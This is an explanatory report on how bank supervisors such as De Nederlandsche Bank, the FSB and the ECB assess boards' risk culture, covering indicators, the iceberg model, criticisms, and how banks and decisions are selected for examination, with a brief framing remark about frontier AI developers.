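# How bank supervisors assess risk culture, and whether the method could work at AI developers

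## What risk culture is and why bank supervisors began to assess it

Risk culture is the shared norms, attitudes and habits that shape how people in an organisation notice, discuss and take risks. The term is used mainly in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, several of the public authorities that supervise banks decided to examine the behaviour of a bank's leaders as well as its accounts. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, built the first programme for this. It hired organisational psychologists, who interview board members, reconstruct how a board reached a particular decision and sometimes sit in on its meetings.

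### What a supervisor does, and what the figures leave out

A bank supervisor is a public authority that continuously examines individual banks. Writing rules for banks is a separate activity, usually called regulation. *Bank Culture and the Official Sector* (Held and Noone) explains that supervision means monitoring and inspecting banks to see that they follow the rules and also operate "in a safe and sound manner". That phrase gives supervisors considerable discretion. *Misconduct Risk, Culture, and Supervision* (Chaly, Hennessy and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a standard and not a rule. Supervisors work out what it requires over time, and they use their judgement about whether a bank's activities endanger its solvency.

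An external auditor has a narrower job, which is to check the bank's annual accounts and report to shareholders on whether the accounts give a fair picture of its finances. A supervisor assesses whether the bank will stay sound, keeps most of its findings confidential, and can order the bank to change how it works.

For most of their history, bank supervisors have relied on two kinds of figures, capital and liquidity. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. A bank with €100 billion of loans and other assets and €92 billion of deposits and other debts has €8 billion of capital, and it can lose that much before its debts exceed its assets. Liquidity is the cash a bank has, plus the assets it can quickly turn into cash, to pay people who want their money back. A bank with plenty of capital can still fail within days if depositors withdraw money faster than it can sell assets.

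Both figures measure how large a shock the bank could take today. A supervisor can't learn from either whether the board will approve a takeover next year that nobody has examined properly, or whether a risk manager who spots a problem will dare to report it. Chaly and colleagues point out that a good culture can prevent losses but, unlike equity capital, can't absorb them. The two are connected because the bank eventually pays for bad behaviour out of its capital. By Chaly and colleagues' count, large financial firms had paid more than $320 billion in fines worldwide in connection with employee misconduct.

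### Risk culture, governance and compliance

The common vocabulary for risk culture comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and supervisors. The FSB (2014) defines risk culture as the norms, attitudes and behaviour related to how people in an institution notice, take and manage risks. It does not prescribe a "target" culture that every bank should have. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, uses a similar definition in its *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024).

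Held and Noone, both lawyers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, avoid the term "risk culture" because they think the word "risk" draws attention to controls and away from the wider question of how people make choices. Their worry is reasonable, but a supervisor whose legal task is the soundness of banks has to connect what it sees in a meeting to some danger for the bank, and the narrower term is a reminder to do so.

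Assessors cannot observe a norm directly, so they infer it from behaviour and give more weight to what a bank does than to what it has written down. Held and Noone would look at whom a bank hires, dismisses and rewards before looking at its stated criteria for those decisions.

Governance is the formal structure: who sits on which committee, who reports to whom, which policies apply. Frank Elderson, who signed the foreword to DNB's book on its programme and is now vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, separates the two with a computing metaphor. Elderson (2023), in *Treading softly yet boldly*, calls policies and board composition the "hardware" of governance and the way people behave within them the "software". A board may have the right number of independent members and a well-drafted charter, and its chief executive may still close each discussion by announcing that everyone agrees.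 (The line is less clean in practice. The ECB counts the formal arrangements as one component of risk culture.)

Compliance means keeping to laws and internal rules, and it also differs from risk culture, since a bank can obey every rule on lending and still lend recklessly. Held and Noone describe a subsidiary of JPMorgan Chase that controlled the output of some old, expensive power plants in California. Under the state's auction rules, a plant that won one hour of production also received a contract for the two hours on either side, because turbines need time to start and stop. The traders bid below the market price for the hour before midnight, won, and then asked $999 per megawatt-hour for the hours after midnight, when the market price was around $12. The firm eventually gave up $125 million in profits and paid a penalty of $285 million. Its traders had studied the rules carefully but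 treated them as a game. An assessment of culture tries to find this attitude, more than gaps in knowledge.

### The people whom assessors examine

Dutch banks have two boards. The management board consists of the executives who run the bank, and the supervisory board consists of non-executives who oversee and advise them. The supervisory board is part of the bank and is separate from the public supervisor. Banks in Britain and the United States usually have a one-tier system, in which executives and non-executives sit on a single board. Most of DNB's work on behaviour has focused on management boards.

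Banks also employ risk, compliance and audit staff, known as control functions, to check the business units. Bankers speak of "three lines of defence": the business units that take the risks, the risk and compliance staff who check those units, and the internal auditors who check both.

All of these people are supposed to provide challenge, which means questioning or opposing a proposal before the board decides on it. European guidelines require the supervisory board to be ready and able to do so. In DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 book about the programme's first five years, a DNB lawyer divides that requirement into a structural part and a social part. Structurally, the board needs enough members with the right expertise, enough time, and information that arrives before the meeting. Socially, members must stand firm against the executives, with enough tact to keep a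 sense of common interest. A supervisor can check much of the structural part from documents, but to assess the social part it has to find out how people behave towards each other.

### Why supervisors turned to behaviour

DNB concluded from the 2008 crisis that the formal structures at banks had been less of a problem than the way boards and managers behaved inside them. Rules on capital and liquidity had not stopped excessive risk-taking, so it thought more rules of the same kind would not be enough. DNB gave two other reasons to assess behaviour: the financial system depends on public trust, which the behaviour of banks affects, and Dutch law already requires banks to run "controlled and sound" operations, which DNB takes to include how people behave.

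Scandals that came to light after the crisis strengthened the case. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate, calculated from the rates at which large banks reported that they could borrow from one another, and it was used in mortgages and other contracts worldwide. Between at least 2003 and early 2011, derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank asked the colleagues who submitted its figures to move them to suit the traders' own positions. Traders at other banks did much the same. DNB lists fines of €774 million for Rabobank, €260 million for Royal Bank of Scotland and €259 million for Deutsche Bank. A second scandal followed, over the rigging of foreign exchange rates. Held and Noone point out that the traders involved kept using chat rooms to collude even though they knew investigators had found evidence of LIBOR collusion in chat rooms.

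The FSB's consultation draft, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), cites LIBOR and the "London whale" as examples of failed risk culture. The "London whale" was the nickname of a trader in JPMorgan's London office whose unit lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012.

Rabobank blamed the misconduct on individual bad employees and removed them. Chaly and colleagues find that neither bad individuals nor faulty processes can fully explain what happened, since large numbers of employees and managers took part, encouraged the conduct or looked away. This is persuasive for the LIBOR and foreign exchange cases, because those schemes needed traders at several banks to cooperate, and it is hard to see how so many wrongdoers would have found one another if they had been unconnected.

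The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that culture caused the financial crisis. In the press release for its final guidance in April 2014, the FSB said that weaknesses in risk culture "were a root cause" of the crisis. In the abstract of the guidance itself, it said only that such weaknesses "are often considered" a root cause. Held and Noone, who favour work on culture, concede that the empirical case for treating culture as a risk to the whole financial system is still underdeveloped.

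Chaly and colleagues use standard economics to argue that culture should not be left to the banks alone, even though banks have every reason to avoid ruin. A bank's failure or scandal hurts people outside it, so the bank will spend less on prevention than would be best for society. Employees on annual bonuses may gain from risks that harm the shareholders. And a bank that invests in better conduct may lose business to competitors that chase short-term profit.

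Elderson responds to three other objections: that culture lies outside a supervisor's mandate, that supervisors who attend board meetings are trying to steer the bank, and that culture is too vague to supervise. In the European Union, the law clearly answers the first, because the Capital Requirements Directive requires supervisors to review banks' "corporate culture and values". Elderson answers the second by saying that ECB staff attend only occasionally, watch in silence and do not try to influence decisions. He answers the third by arguing that supervisors can observe behaviour even if culture is hard to measure. That is true, but it answers only part of the objection, because two assessors who watch the same meeting might draw different conclusions from it.

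### The claim that behaviour gives early warning

Assessing risk culture could give supervisors more time to act. According to DNB, behaviour has "a certain predictive quality with respect to future financial performance", so a supervisor can see the risk and step in while the figures still look healthy. A VoxEU column about DNB's experience traces future solvency and liquidity problems to undesirable behaviour in the present. DNB makes a stronger claim on its current public page, *Behaviour and culture in the financial sector*, where it says that behaviour and culture "largely determine" an institution's results. Elderson (2026), in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, says that bad governance is often "the earliest and most reliable warning sign" of trouble.

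These claims come from people who run or ran such programmes, and they need testing. DNB's main example is LIBOR, which shows that behaviour can cost a bank a lot of money, but not that a psychologist in the boardroom would have foreseen the loss, particularly as the manipulation took place on trading desks. Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators can nearly always find something wrong with a collapsed bank's culture and seldom look for the same faults in banks that survived.

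A fair test has to count both misses, where an institution failed without the assessment having warned of it, and false alarms, where no failure followed a warning. False alarms could be common. DNB reported in 2015 that more than half of the boards it had assessed had serious problems with their culture, yet far less than half of the Dutch financial sector has failed. DNB could fairly reply that it often picks institutions it already has doubts about, and that a board that improves after a warning should count as a success. But counting those successes makes the method harder to test, because an institution that survives after a warning may have improved or may never have been in danger. Outsiders cannot check individual cases either, because DNB makes every example in its book anonymous to protect supervisory confidentiality.

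### How the practice spread

DNB set out its policy on ethical culture in 2009 and says the programme began in 2010. However, the VoxEU column also describes culture as a key monitoring theme "since 2011", and Chaly and colleagues date the specialist unit to 2011. At first, many people, including some at DNB, doubted that a central bank should do this work and thought it better left to consultants. By 2015 DNB had carried out 52 assessments at banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices (a table in the same book adds up to 54).

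The FSB's guidance of April 2014 gave supervisors elsewhere a written framework for assessing risk culture, which many of them had been doing without one. Julie Dickson, the Canadian supervisor who chaired the FSB group responsible for the guidance, said at the time that risk culture had "long been an informal part of supervision".

In the euro area, the ECB began in 2015 by reviewing governance and risk appetite at all the large banks. By 2023 its staff were observing board meetings and had started more thorough risk culture examinations at a few banks. Its draft guide of July 2024 drew over 1,000 comments. The ECB (2026) announced in June that it would replace the guide with a report limited to good practices, which it plans to publish in the first quarter of 2027. Elderson insists that the commitment to sound risk culture has not changed, but a bank may disregard the good practices if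 it has other arrangements that suit it better.

Australia's prudential regulator started risk culture assessments in 2015. Its best-known work is a 2018 inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which followed a string of scandals at the bank. The inquiry concluded that years of success had "dulled the senses of the institution" and that the bank had made key decisions without adequate challenge. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has relied mainly on conferences and speeches. Held and Noone rank the methods of different authorities by how much they demand of banks. New York's is at the least demanding end, followed by DNB's use of behavioural science, with British law on the personal accountability of senior managers at the most demanding end.

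DNB's method is the most developed attempt to examine directly how the people in charge of a risky business make decisions together. This report covers what such an examination involves and whether it gives warning of failure often enough to justify the intrusion. The findings also bear on whether anyone could use the method at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leaders, like those of banks, make decisions that put outsiders at risk.

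## Deciding what to look for: the Financial Stability Board's indicators and the Dutch model

Before assessors interview a board or watch it meet, they have to decide what would count as a finding. Supervisors have two main schemes for this. The FSB's guidance of April 2014 covers the whole bank and lists practices that supervisors hope to see at every level. DNB's model deals mostly with the management board and is meant to explain why its members behave as they do.

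### The FSB's foundations and indicators

The FSB starts from three "foundational elements". Risk governance is the division of work between the board, the chief risk officer (the executive in charge of the risk staff) and the internal auditors. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk the bank is willing to take, set out in a written statement and turned into limits. Compensation concerns whether pay is adjusted for the risks employees take on the bank's behalf. In its consultation draft of November 2013, the FSB wrote that these elements contribute to a sound risk culture but do not determine it. A supervisor who finds all three in good order still has to find out how people at the bank behave.

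The four indicators that serve that purpose are tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list. The FSB's draft broke the indicators down into 33 numbered points, nearly all of which describe a healthy bank. The ECB's 2024 draft guide lists signs of trouble, which it calls "red flags", under almost the same headings.

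Tone from the top covers what the board and senior management do about risk as well as what they tell staff about it. A supervisor would compare the risk appetite statement with the strategy the board approved, and would ask middle managers what they think their superiors want. One good sign is that directors know which parts of the bank are unusually profitable and question them harder as a result. High profit is often a reward for taking risk, so a unit that earns far more than its competitors may be running risks that its reports don't show. The ECB lists a dismissive attitude among staff towards compliance and supervision as a bad sign. The FSB expects staff to copy their leaders over time, so a supervisor who found this attitude on a trading floor would look for its origin higher up.

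For accountability, the supervisor looks at who is responsible for each risk and what happens to people who ignore a limit. A good test is whether the bank penalises a trader who breaks a limit but makes money. The FSB asks for consequences whether or not the bank gained. Weak accountability often shows in how problems are escalated, or passed up to more senior people. A business unit may report a problem to the risk department and then treat it as that department's responsibility. The FSB holds that the unit that created the risk remains responsible for it after reporting it.

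The indicator for communication and challenge covers whether people can disagree with a proposal, and whether the control functions have enough standing for their disagreement to matter. A supervisor can look for questions and objections in the minutes and find out how the chief risk officer reaches the board. Direct access is a good sign, but it counts for little if the officer hasn't used it for three years. The ECB lists executives filtering the control functions' reports as a red flag.

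The FSB's scheme covers pay twice. Its foundations include the pay rules a bank should have, and its incentives indicator covers what those rules reward in practice, along with promotion and training. The FSB suggests that a bank might consider its chief risk officer as a candidate for chief executive, which would be a sign of strength because ambitious employees learn from promotions what the bank values. The ECB gives a clear example of weakness, in which a bank's clauses for withholding or reclaiming bonuses exist "only as a formality".

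The FSB warned supervisors not to read any indicator in isolation. A bank may hold open debates but still have a pay scheme that rewards staff for ignoring what was said. The FSB also wanted supervisors to look for the causes of their ordinary findings. If three departments are each a year late in fixing problems that auditors found, a supervisor could record three findings, or could ask whether the board has ever objected to such delays.

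Many of the 33 points concern whether the bank has "mechanisms" or "processes", for instance to let people express other views. This makes them easy to check, but a bank can also satisfy them on paper. Only five points are listed under challenge, compared with 13 under tone from the top.

The FSB's *Archives* record responses to the draft from 28 organisations. The FSB's published list (2014) includes Deutsche Bank, HSBC and several associations of insurers and actuaries. The four-part scheme survived the consultation, but "effective challenge" became "effective communication and challenge", as the headings in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014) show. The addition has some substance, because directors can only challenge a proposal that somebody has explained to them. If a board asks few questions, the reason may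 be a lack of information more than a lack of courage.

Other wording became milder. The FSB had blamed the financial crisis on "failures" in risk culture and now wrote of "weaknesses". In the draft it had declined to define a "good" or "bad" culture, and in the final text it declined to set a "target" culture. On releasing the guidance, the FSB described it as a basis for supervisors and firms to develop "a shared understanding" of the firm's risk culture. This modest aim leaves open what a supervisor should do when the two disagree about that culture.

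### The Dutch iceberg

DNB pictures culture as an iceberg. The part above the waterline is the behaviour that assessors can see or reconstruct, which DNB sorts into decision-making, leadership and communication. Group dynamics, the patterns in how board members deal with one another, are below the waterline. Mindset, the beliefs that the members share and seldom state, is at the bottom. In most inspections, DNB examines decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics as standard subjects and looks for the mindsets behind them.

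The ECB's draft guide uses much the same layers and defines the lower ones more precisely. Group dynamics include the group's composition, cohesion and handling of conflict, as well as status, trust and psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without suffering for it. A collective mindset consists of deeply held beliefs and assumptions, for example about the nature of risk or the role of a leader.

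The model's structure comes from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1980s Schein divided an organisation's culture into three levels: artefacts, which a visitor can see and hear; the values that members profess; and basic assumptions, which members no longer notice. He thought that assumptions form when a solution works so many times that the group forgets it had a choice. Suppose a bank has made money for fifteen years by trusting its founder's instinct. Its managers may now assume that instinct works better than analysis, and they won't mention this in an interview, because it doesn't occur to them that another bank might work differently. Assessors therefore have to infer mindset from behaviour and from what people take for granted when they explain it.

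DNB replaced the middle layer of Schein's model, professed values, with group dynamics. This makes sense for a supervisor, since nearly every bank professes admirable values. The FSB stayed closer to Schein on this layer. One group of points in its draft concerns whether a bank's "espoused values", Schein's own term, reach its staff.

The layers matter most for choosing remedies. Sending board papers earlier will help if the board decides badly because they arrive late, but not if members already know what is wrong with a proposal and are afraid to mention it. However, there is less evidence about the deeper layers. Minutes can show that the finance director asked no questions about a loan, but not that the director thinks asking would be disloyal.

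### A chief executive whom nobody contradicts

In its first five years of assessing culture, DNB found that one of the main risks was a dominant chief executive with a docile board. For example, such a chief executive might propose buying a smaller lender, and the board might approve the purchase in twenty minutes without asking a question.

An assessor who works from the FSB's list would ask whether the board promotes an open exchange of views, whether the chief risk officer took part in the decision from an early stage, and whether the bank regularly finds out if employees think they can dissent. The FSB also asks whether talent development and succession planning "help to lessen the influence of dominant personalities". This unusual indicator is useful because a chief executive with no plausible successor is hard to oppose, since the directors would have no one to take over if the chief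 executive left. The assessor would probably find that the bank lacks safeguards against domination, and would list the missing ones.

An assessor using DNB's model would start by trying to explain the twenty minutes. The directors may have been afraid. They may have settled the matter over dinner the week before, making the meeting a formality. DNB found boards where informal decision-making had made the formal organisation "obsolete". Or each director may have left takeovers to the chief executive and expected the same deference when the board discussed the director's own division. An outsider would see the same silence in each case. Fear is mostly a matter of group dynamics, while mutual deference may rest on a shared belief that a good colleague stays out of other people's business.

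Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A frightened board may need a stronger chair or, eventually, a different chief executive. A board that decides over dinner has to move its real discussion back to a meeting that the risk department attends. Directors who defer to one another have to accept that they are jointly responsible for the whole bank. DNB reports that after its assessments some institutions organised more "countervailing power", involved control functions earlier and strengthened the role of independent directors. It also reports that in some cases board members were dismissed.

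Each scheme has a gap that the other partly fills. DNB's four standard subjects don't include pay, so an assessor who used only those could miss that the chief executive sets the other directors' bonuses. The FSB's list covers pay and would lead the assessor to check. But a bank could do what the FSB's list looks for, such as giving its chief risk officer access to the board, writing a succession plan and running an annual survey on openness, and its chief executive might still never hear an objection. It therefore makes sense for an assessor to use the FSB's list to check that nothing important is left out, and DNB's layers to work out what a finding means.

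### The dispute over standards

Neither the FSB nor DNB prescribes a good culture. The FSB's reason is that risk cultures vary with a firm's history and with national culture. But both schemes favor some cultures over others. A board that never argues does badly under both, and DNB must have applied some standard to report serious problems at more than half of the boards it assessed.

DNB says it aims to identify patterns in a board's behaviour and then assess the risks that those patterns pose to "financial soundness and stability". A forceful chief executive therefore counts as a finding only when assessors can show how the forcefulness could hurt the bank, for instance because the board bought a lender without hearing what the risk department knew about its loans. This approach is defensible, and it requires more of assessors than a list of indicators does.

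Paradigm Risk Consulting, a London consultancy, gave the FSB a much more hostile view. Its paper *To boldly supervise* (2014) opens with a passage from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that uncritical people will always find confirmation of their theories. The worry is that assessors who expect a domineering chief executive will interpret silence in the boardroom as fear, and an argument as proof that the board doesn't function. Paradigm thought that supervisors were neither trained nor "value-neutral" enough to observe a culture objectively, and that they would concentrate on the parts they could see and document. It also disliked the word "indicators" because, in its view, the word implies a simple relation between a practice and a culture, which invites firms to manage the practice.

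Paradigm also set out five conditions for an intervention to work. Supervisors must observe reliably, diagnose correctly, report accurately and prescribe the right action, and the action must have no unintended consequences. If, for illustration, each condition held four times in five, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Paradigm concluded that supervisors should treat intervention in specific behaviours as a "nuclear option".

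That conclusion seems too strong. Many of the steps DNB describes are small and easy to reverse, such as bringing the risk department into a discussion sooner. DNB's use of psychologists also partly answers the complaint about training. Popper's point is harder to answer, because trained psychologists can also find what they expect. The procedure has to guard against this, for example by requiring a search for evidence against each finding and a comparison of documents, interviews and observation.

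Paradigm also argued from the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's culture affected decisions in ways that even insiders did not realise. Paradigm inferred that a board's view of its own culture will be partial, and that supervisors' views will be too unless they pay attention to the sources of partiality. The first inference is sound, but the second is weaker because outsiders do not share all the habits that blind insiders. This is one of the better reasons for having an outside assessor.

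Paradigm also quoted Schein, who denied that a strong culture is necessarily an effective one and thought that a culture's content and its fit with the firm's circumstances mattered more than its strength. The FSB had asked supervisors to assess the "strength and effectiveness" of a culture in managing risks, and had cited a definition of risk culture from the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms. Paradigm has a point, because a close-knit board that shares a mistaken belief about house prices may be more dangerous than a board whose members often disagree.

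In *Feedback on the FSB's Consultative Document*, three British academics, Ashby, Power and Palermo, raised a related concern that supervisors might push firms towards cultural stereotypes, when what works at one firm may fail at another. Their earlier research, which Paradigm quoted at length, found that before the crisis many organisations did not know, or did not care, how they were balancing risk-taking against control. This suggests that a supervisor could instead ask the board what balance it believes it has struck and compare the answer with how the bank behaves. That avoids prescribing a culture, but a board might knowingly choose a reckless balance, and the supervisor would still have to judge how much risk is too much.

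Dutch bankers had nearly the opposite complaint, that they could not tell what DNB wanted. DNB tried a metric and then dropped it. A metric would have given the banks a clear target, but they could have improved the number instead of their behaviour, much as Paradigm feared with indicators.

DNB's other answers to the bankers include its brochures for the sector, which give examples of good and bad behaviour so that institutions can see what it expects. It also gives each board it assesses a confidential report on both the risks and what works in the boardroom. DNB also cites an evaluation by an independent Dutch consultancy, which involved board members of nine institutions, experts and the Ministry of Finance. According to DNB, the consultancy praised DNB's method of turning "soft" aspects of behaviour into measurable variables and found that it led to concrete recommendations. This is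 fairly weak evidence, because the board members came from a handful of institutions and were commenting on their own supervisor. It also doesn't show whether a bank that DNB has never assessed could work out from the brochures what to change.

### The European Central Bank's guide

The ECB went further than DNB in writing down its expectations. The ECB (2024) intended its draft guide to replace a supervisory statement from 2016. The draft combines the FSB's and DNB's schemes. Its four dimensions closely follow the FSB's indicators, but add leadership to tone from the top and diversity to communication and challenge. Behavioural patterns run through all four, and the ECB, like DNB, traces these patterns to group dynamics and collective mindsets.

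The ECB's most practical addition is its table of red flags, which separates faults in formal governance from faults in behaviour. Under communication and challenge, for example, the governance flags include a defective whistleblowing process, while the behavioural flags include a culture of fear in which people are unwilling to report mistakes. The distinction helps assessors because a bank can have a sound whistleblowing process that staff are too frightened to use. The ECB adds that a deficiency may have causes other than risk culture, so a red flag is a reason to investigate rather than a finding.

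In the draft, the ECB also expects banks themselves to define their culture, measure whether people adhere to it, and discuss it regularly at board level. It uses the term "culture risk" for the danger that the actions of leaders and staff will diverge from the bank's stated values. The draft's examples of good practice vary in quality. One bank reduces the variable pay of employees whose actions breach risk limits, which gives employees a financial reason to stay within them. Others rely on blogs by board members, a "risk culture dashboard" or posters about compliance in meeting rooms, all of which a bank could adopt within a month without changing how anyone behaves.

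Many banks objected to the draft, though not always to its substance. The European Savings and Retail Banking Group (ESBG) urged the ECB to wait for new guidelines on internal governance from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common guidelines for bank supervisors. It feared the two documents would overlap or contradict each other. In October 2025 the ECB still expected to publish a final guide "well into 2026". On 26 June 2026 it dropped the guide in favour of the report on good practices.

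The change affects how supervisors may justify their concerns. Elderson wrote on the same day that departing from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction", and that supervisors should explain how their concerns relate to the law and to the risks at the particular bank. This resembles DNB's standard. An ECB supervisor who thinks a few members dominate a board's discussions cannot rely on the table of red flags alone, and has to show what the domination puts at risk.

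In 2026 the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank supervision, consulted on guidelines that treat a bank's risk culture as part of supervisory review. According to Starling, a firm that specialises in organisational culture, the draft includes a warning that complying with the rules does not guarantee that risks are contained.

The EBA published the final report on its guidelines on 5 November 2026, according to RegAlert's *Governance regulation in European Union*. That removes the ECB's stated reason for waiting, but the ECB has yet to publish its own report. Until it does, assessors can use the 2024 draft to find questions to ask a bank, but they can't cite it as a statement of what the ECB requires.

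## Choosing a bank, a team and a decision to examine

DNB supervises far more institutions than its behavioural specialists could examine. *To catch a frisbee* (Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues, 2018) puts the team at about ten people, or roughly 1.5% of DNB's supervisory capacity, and says that each examination takes 20 to 25 interviews. The team's head reports that it carried out around 100 examinations between April 2011 and mid-2018, or about 14 a year across banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices (Nuijts, 2018, *The next step*).

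### How DNB picks an institution

DNB chooses which institutions to examine based on risk, and a case can reach the team in two ways. One is a sector-wide analysis of "risk drivers", DNB's term for the features of an institution that tend to cause trouble later. The four drivers are business model and strategy; behaviour, culture and governance; infrastructure and IT; and risk management. Large changes in a board's membership or unsound behaviour by a key figure would draw attention in this analysis.

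The other way to choose a bank is to respond to a signal about one institution. DNB describes a mid-sized institution with a history of compliance and integrity problems. It was also under financial strain and took up a disproportionate amount of its supervisors' time. The supervisors had fined it for integrity violations and intervened to give risk management an explicit place in the organisation, but neither step had much effect. They then asked for behavioural expertise, explaining that "there's something about the way these people behave that we can't figure out".

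The request was sensible because the ordinary remedies had failed and the failures seemed to have a common cause. But the specialists arrived after the violations and the fine, so the case fits poorly with the claim that behaviour gives early warning. Supervisors are more likely to reach a bank before it is in trouble through the sector-wide analysis.

Sometimes one set of examinations leads to another. While studying how boards made decisions, DNB noticed that many institutions were attempting large changes under pressure from customers, politicians and shareholders. So in 2014 DNB and the AFM, the Dutch authority for financial markets, examined several banks' and insurers' capacity for change.

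Selecting institutions by risk limits what the results show about the whole sector. DNB's *Gedrag en Cultuur in de Nederlandse financiële sector*, a brochure from 2015, reports essential risks in 34 of 54 examinations, or 63%. The share among all Dutch financial institutions may differ, because DNB mainly examines those that show warning signs or have a large influence on financial stability. DNB also examined nine institutions more than once, so the 54 examinations covered at most 45 institutions.

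The same caution applies to DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), which reviews examinations at 19 banks, nine of them from outside the Netherlands. It reports problems with the quality of the executive board's decision-making at half of the 19 banks, but a specific concern had prompted most of the examinations. Small banks that give no cause for concern seldom enter the sample, so nobody knows how often assessors would find the same faults there. This also makes the results hard to use in statistical tests.

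### Four types of examination

Once DNB has picked an institution, it has to decide what kind of examination to carry out. In its 2015 book it lists four.

Most early examinations covered board effectiveness, meaning how directors decide, lead, communicate and deal with one another, and whether their behaviour harms the institution. This type of examination suits concerns about the people at the top, such as a chief executive whom nobody contradicts.

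A risk culture examination looks at behaviour that affects how people notice, take and manage risks. It can focus on one part of a bank, such as a trading desk or the compliance department. This would have made it the better choice for a problem like the LIBOR manipulation, which took place on trading desks.

Change effectiveness is a bank's ability to carry out a reorganisation or a culture programme. Examining it is useful when supervisors accept the bank's plan but doubt that the bank will put it into practice. DNB agrees the focus of these examinations with the bank because it wants the bank's commitment to the result.

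Root cause analysis looks for behavioural explanations of difficult problems that keep coming back, as they did at the mid-sized institution. DNB does this work off-site, which makes it less intrusive than the other three but gives assessors fewer chances to see how people behave.

DNB has since added other types. One examines how thoroughly an institution prepared a new strategy, and another, called "integrity climate", looks for the behavioural causes of misconduct. In October 2017 the European system for supervising large banks approved the frameworks for board effectiveness and capacity for change, after a task force chaired by Nuijts had tested them at banks in five countries.

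### The team and its legal basis

According to *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019), from 2010 DNB recruited four organisational psychologists, two management experts specialising in change, and two lawyers with banking experience. Two members of DNB's existing integrity unit also spent seven months reading research on organisational psychology, leadership and decision-making. The mix suits the task because a psychologist may be able to explain why a board falls silent, but someone also has to judge whether a proposed remedy would work and whether the finding relates to a legal duty. At least two specialists carry out each examination to guard against bias.

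The specialists work in a separate expert centre so that they can challenge DNB's regular supervisors as well as the bank. They still rely on those supervisors' knowledge of the bank's business, past incidents and directors. The specialists also ask whether the supervisors and the bank trust each other, since a board may seem secretive only because of bad experiences with its supervisor.

Working so closely together is risky because the regular supervisors pass on their suspicions along with their facts, and the specialists may then find what they expect. The separate centre protects against this only if the specialists are willing to tell their colleagues that a suspicion was wrong.

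Some bankers told Conley and colleagues that the assessors were too junior. One interviewee said older directors were annoyed at having a 32-year-old in the room to judge their work. The nine staff members introduced in DNB's 2015 book were aged from about 30 to 57, and a few had worked in banks, one as a regional managing director. So the complaint is only partly fair, but it is a good reason to include someone with banking experience in any team that has to face a board.

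The main legal basis is Article 3:17 of the Dutch Financial Supervision Act, which requires "controlled and sound" operations. The article also puts into Dutch law a European requirement for "robust governance arrangements".

This is a firmer basis for examining a board than for telling it what culture to have. A consultant told Conley and colleagues that DNB can't cite a law that forbids a dominant chief executive, so it has to rely on argument and pressure.

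### Desk research and the central question

The specialists begin by using documents to study the bank's market, business model and main risks, and to work out who the key people are and what motivates them. They also read about the bank's committees, division of responsibilities, staff surveys, pay incentives and succession plans.

From this they develop a central question, which DNB also calls a hypothesis. At one large institution, the regular supervisors couldn't tell whether the management board or the supervisory board was in charge. The specialists mapped the relationships at the top, including how often the chief executive and the chair of the supervisory board were in contact and what that contact was like. They decided to examine how effective the supervisory board was, because it seemed to be the main link between the executives and two large shareholders.

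A narrow question like this keeps the work manageable. Because the hypothesis could turn out to be false, the team should write down in advance what would count against it. In this example, minutes showing that the executives regularly settled matters directly with the shareholders would suggest that the supervisory board was less important than the team had assumed.

### The key decision

The specialists then choose one decision and reconstruct how the board reached it. DNB looks for a strategic decision, such as an acquisition, a new product or a programme to change how staff behave, rather than an operational one, such as a credit policy, which is easier to settle by calculation. Directors considering an acquisition have to weigh things that nobody can calculate, so the way they treat one another has more influence on the result.

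Assessors learn more by asking about a real decision than by asking general questions. If they ask six directors whether their board welcomes challenge, probably all six will say yes, and most will believe it. They can instead ask about last year's purchase of a smaller lender, and find out when the chief risk officer first saw the proposal, who objected, and whether the objection changed anything. They can then compare the six accounts of the same meeting with one another and with the minutes, and ask about any differences.

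DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture*, which draws on about 30 examinations from 2011 and 2012, contains sample questions about "decision-making process X", where X stands for the chosen decision. Assessors ask which risks of X the board did and did not discuss, whose votes were decisive and why, and whether the board separated its assumptions from the facts. The answers also help assessors examine the lower layers of DNB's iceberg, for instance when a director explains why he kept quiet about X.

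If the assessors choose the wrong decision to examine, they can misjudge the whole board. Directors may agree to a routine change in lending limits because the calculations leave little to argue about, and assessors could mistake this for docility. A rescue that the board had to approve in one weekend shows how it behaves in an emergency, which may be very different from how it normally behaves. If the decision is eight years old, some of the directors will have left and the others will remember the outcome better than the discussion. If the decision is still open, the assessors' questions may influence it.

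If supervisors choose a decision because it turned out badly, hindsight can distort their judgement of how it was made. Luck partly determines whether an acquisition makes money, so the result doesn't reliably show how carefully the board decided. Supervisors can avoid much of this problem by choosing a recent decision whose results are still unclear.

The decision also has to suit the central question. To find out whether a supervisory board really oversees the executive board, assessors need a decision that went to both. They should choose it themselves, as DNB does, because a bank would offer its best work. Since one decision may be unusual, they should look for the same pattern in a second one, preferably led by a different director, before reporting it as a habit.

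### The kick-off meeting and the problem of trust

The preparation ends with a meeting between the specialists and the management board, including the chief executive. DNB prefers meeting in person to sending a letter because it believes only personal contact can deal with the board's suspicions, which it thinks are usually healthy. The specialists explain their analysis and the assumptions behind the examination. They also acknowledge that they are asking for openness in an examination the bank cannot refuse, which one board member called "a charged relationship".

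Directors have good reason to be careful, because DNB also runs the "fit and proper" tests that decide whether a person may become a director of a bank. Several bankers told Conley and colleagues that they thought findings about behaviour would reach the people who run these tests. DNB staff denied any direct connection, though some accepted that concerns could get there through the regular supervisors.

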